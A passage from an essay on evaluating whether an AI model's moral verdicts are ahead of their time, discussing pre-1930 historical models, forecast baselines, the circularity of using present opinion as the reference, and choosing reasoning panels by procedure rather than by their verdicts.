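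The forecast is the weak point because modern opinion polling only began in the 1930s, so there is no good record of what share of people in 1929 would have objected. Yakura and colleagues stress that a historical model doesn't establish what the population of its period believed. People's impressions today are no substitute either, since people tend to think the past was more moral than it was. Yakura and colleagues also require the date limit to apply to the finished system, not only to the first stage of training. Later training in conversation could reintroduce modern moral views.

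The cleanest test would be to record a current model's verdicts and forecasts and compare them with public opinion in ten or twenty years. The 2022 forecasts, which run to 2030, provide a baseline. If the model's dissenting verdicts gained support no more often than the argument advantage predicts, there would be no evidence that those verdicts reflected anything beyond which arguments are popular.

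### Who vouches for the reference?

Suppose a model trained on text from before 1930 had condemned dismissing teachers for being married. We would be impressed, because we condemn it too. But if our only reason for trusting the later verdict is that people now accept it, the test shows only that the model agrees with people now, and we have merely assumed that they are right. A society that had become crueller since 1930 could run the same test and count a model's crueller verdicts as better ones.

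Theories of opinion change strengthen this objection. The 2025 study by Strimling and colleagues includes a mathematical model with two kinds of people. One kind is more easily talked into the opinion with the argument advantage than out of it, and the other is equally likely to switch in either direction. When they meet and argue, the favoured opinion gradually spreads through both groups, provided the groups don't start too far apart. Nothing in the equations represents whether the opinion is right. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* likewise describes change that begins among people who care mainly about harm, fairness and liberty and then reaches everyone else, so a model that merely copied those people's verdicts would appear to be ahead of its time.

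The other references have the same problem. The claim that moral philosophers are good judges comes from philosophers themselves. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* studied 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries and found that the vast majority believed in moral expertise and thought that philosophical training contributes to it.

The strongest reply is to judge a reference by how it produces verdicts, not by whether we like them. In-Mind's *Never fear, a moral expert is here* describes this approach to moral expertise. For example, the order in which someone reads two dilemmas shouldn't affect their answers, and we can say so without knowing which answers are right. Researchers could test possible references for sensitivity to order and wording, factual mistakes and contradictions, and choose the best before seeing any verdicts on the test cases. They could also check whether the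 same procedure corrects majorities on factual questions. A reference chosen this way, such as a deliberating panel, can reject a view that most people hold today. A model that sides with the panel in that case can't be getting credit for agreeing with the majority.

This answers the charge of circularity for the choice of verdicts. For someone who thinks a better verdict is simply the one raters would reach after reflection, it may be nearly enough, with the panel roughly approximating that reflection. A moral realist must also assume that people who avoid these errors come closer to the moral truth. That is plausible, because contradictory verdicts can't all be true and factual mistakes can lead to mistakes about what to do. But a person can be well informed, consistent and unaffected by wording, and still not care about anyone else.

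Deciding which influences are irrelevant can itself take a moral judgment, as it did in the comments on Horvath and Wiegmann's article. One reader suggested that "being saved" and "being killed" hint that Carl has different intentions, so people who respond to the wording may be responding to something that usually matters. Horvath replied that nothing in the story suggests Carl wants the fisherman dead.

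The rat-trapping case raises the same difficulty. Two panels could pass every check and still disagree because one gives a rat's suffering more weight. Researchers would then have to decide which panel to use as the reference.
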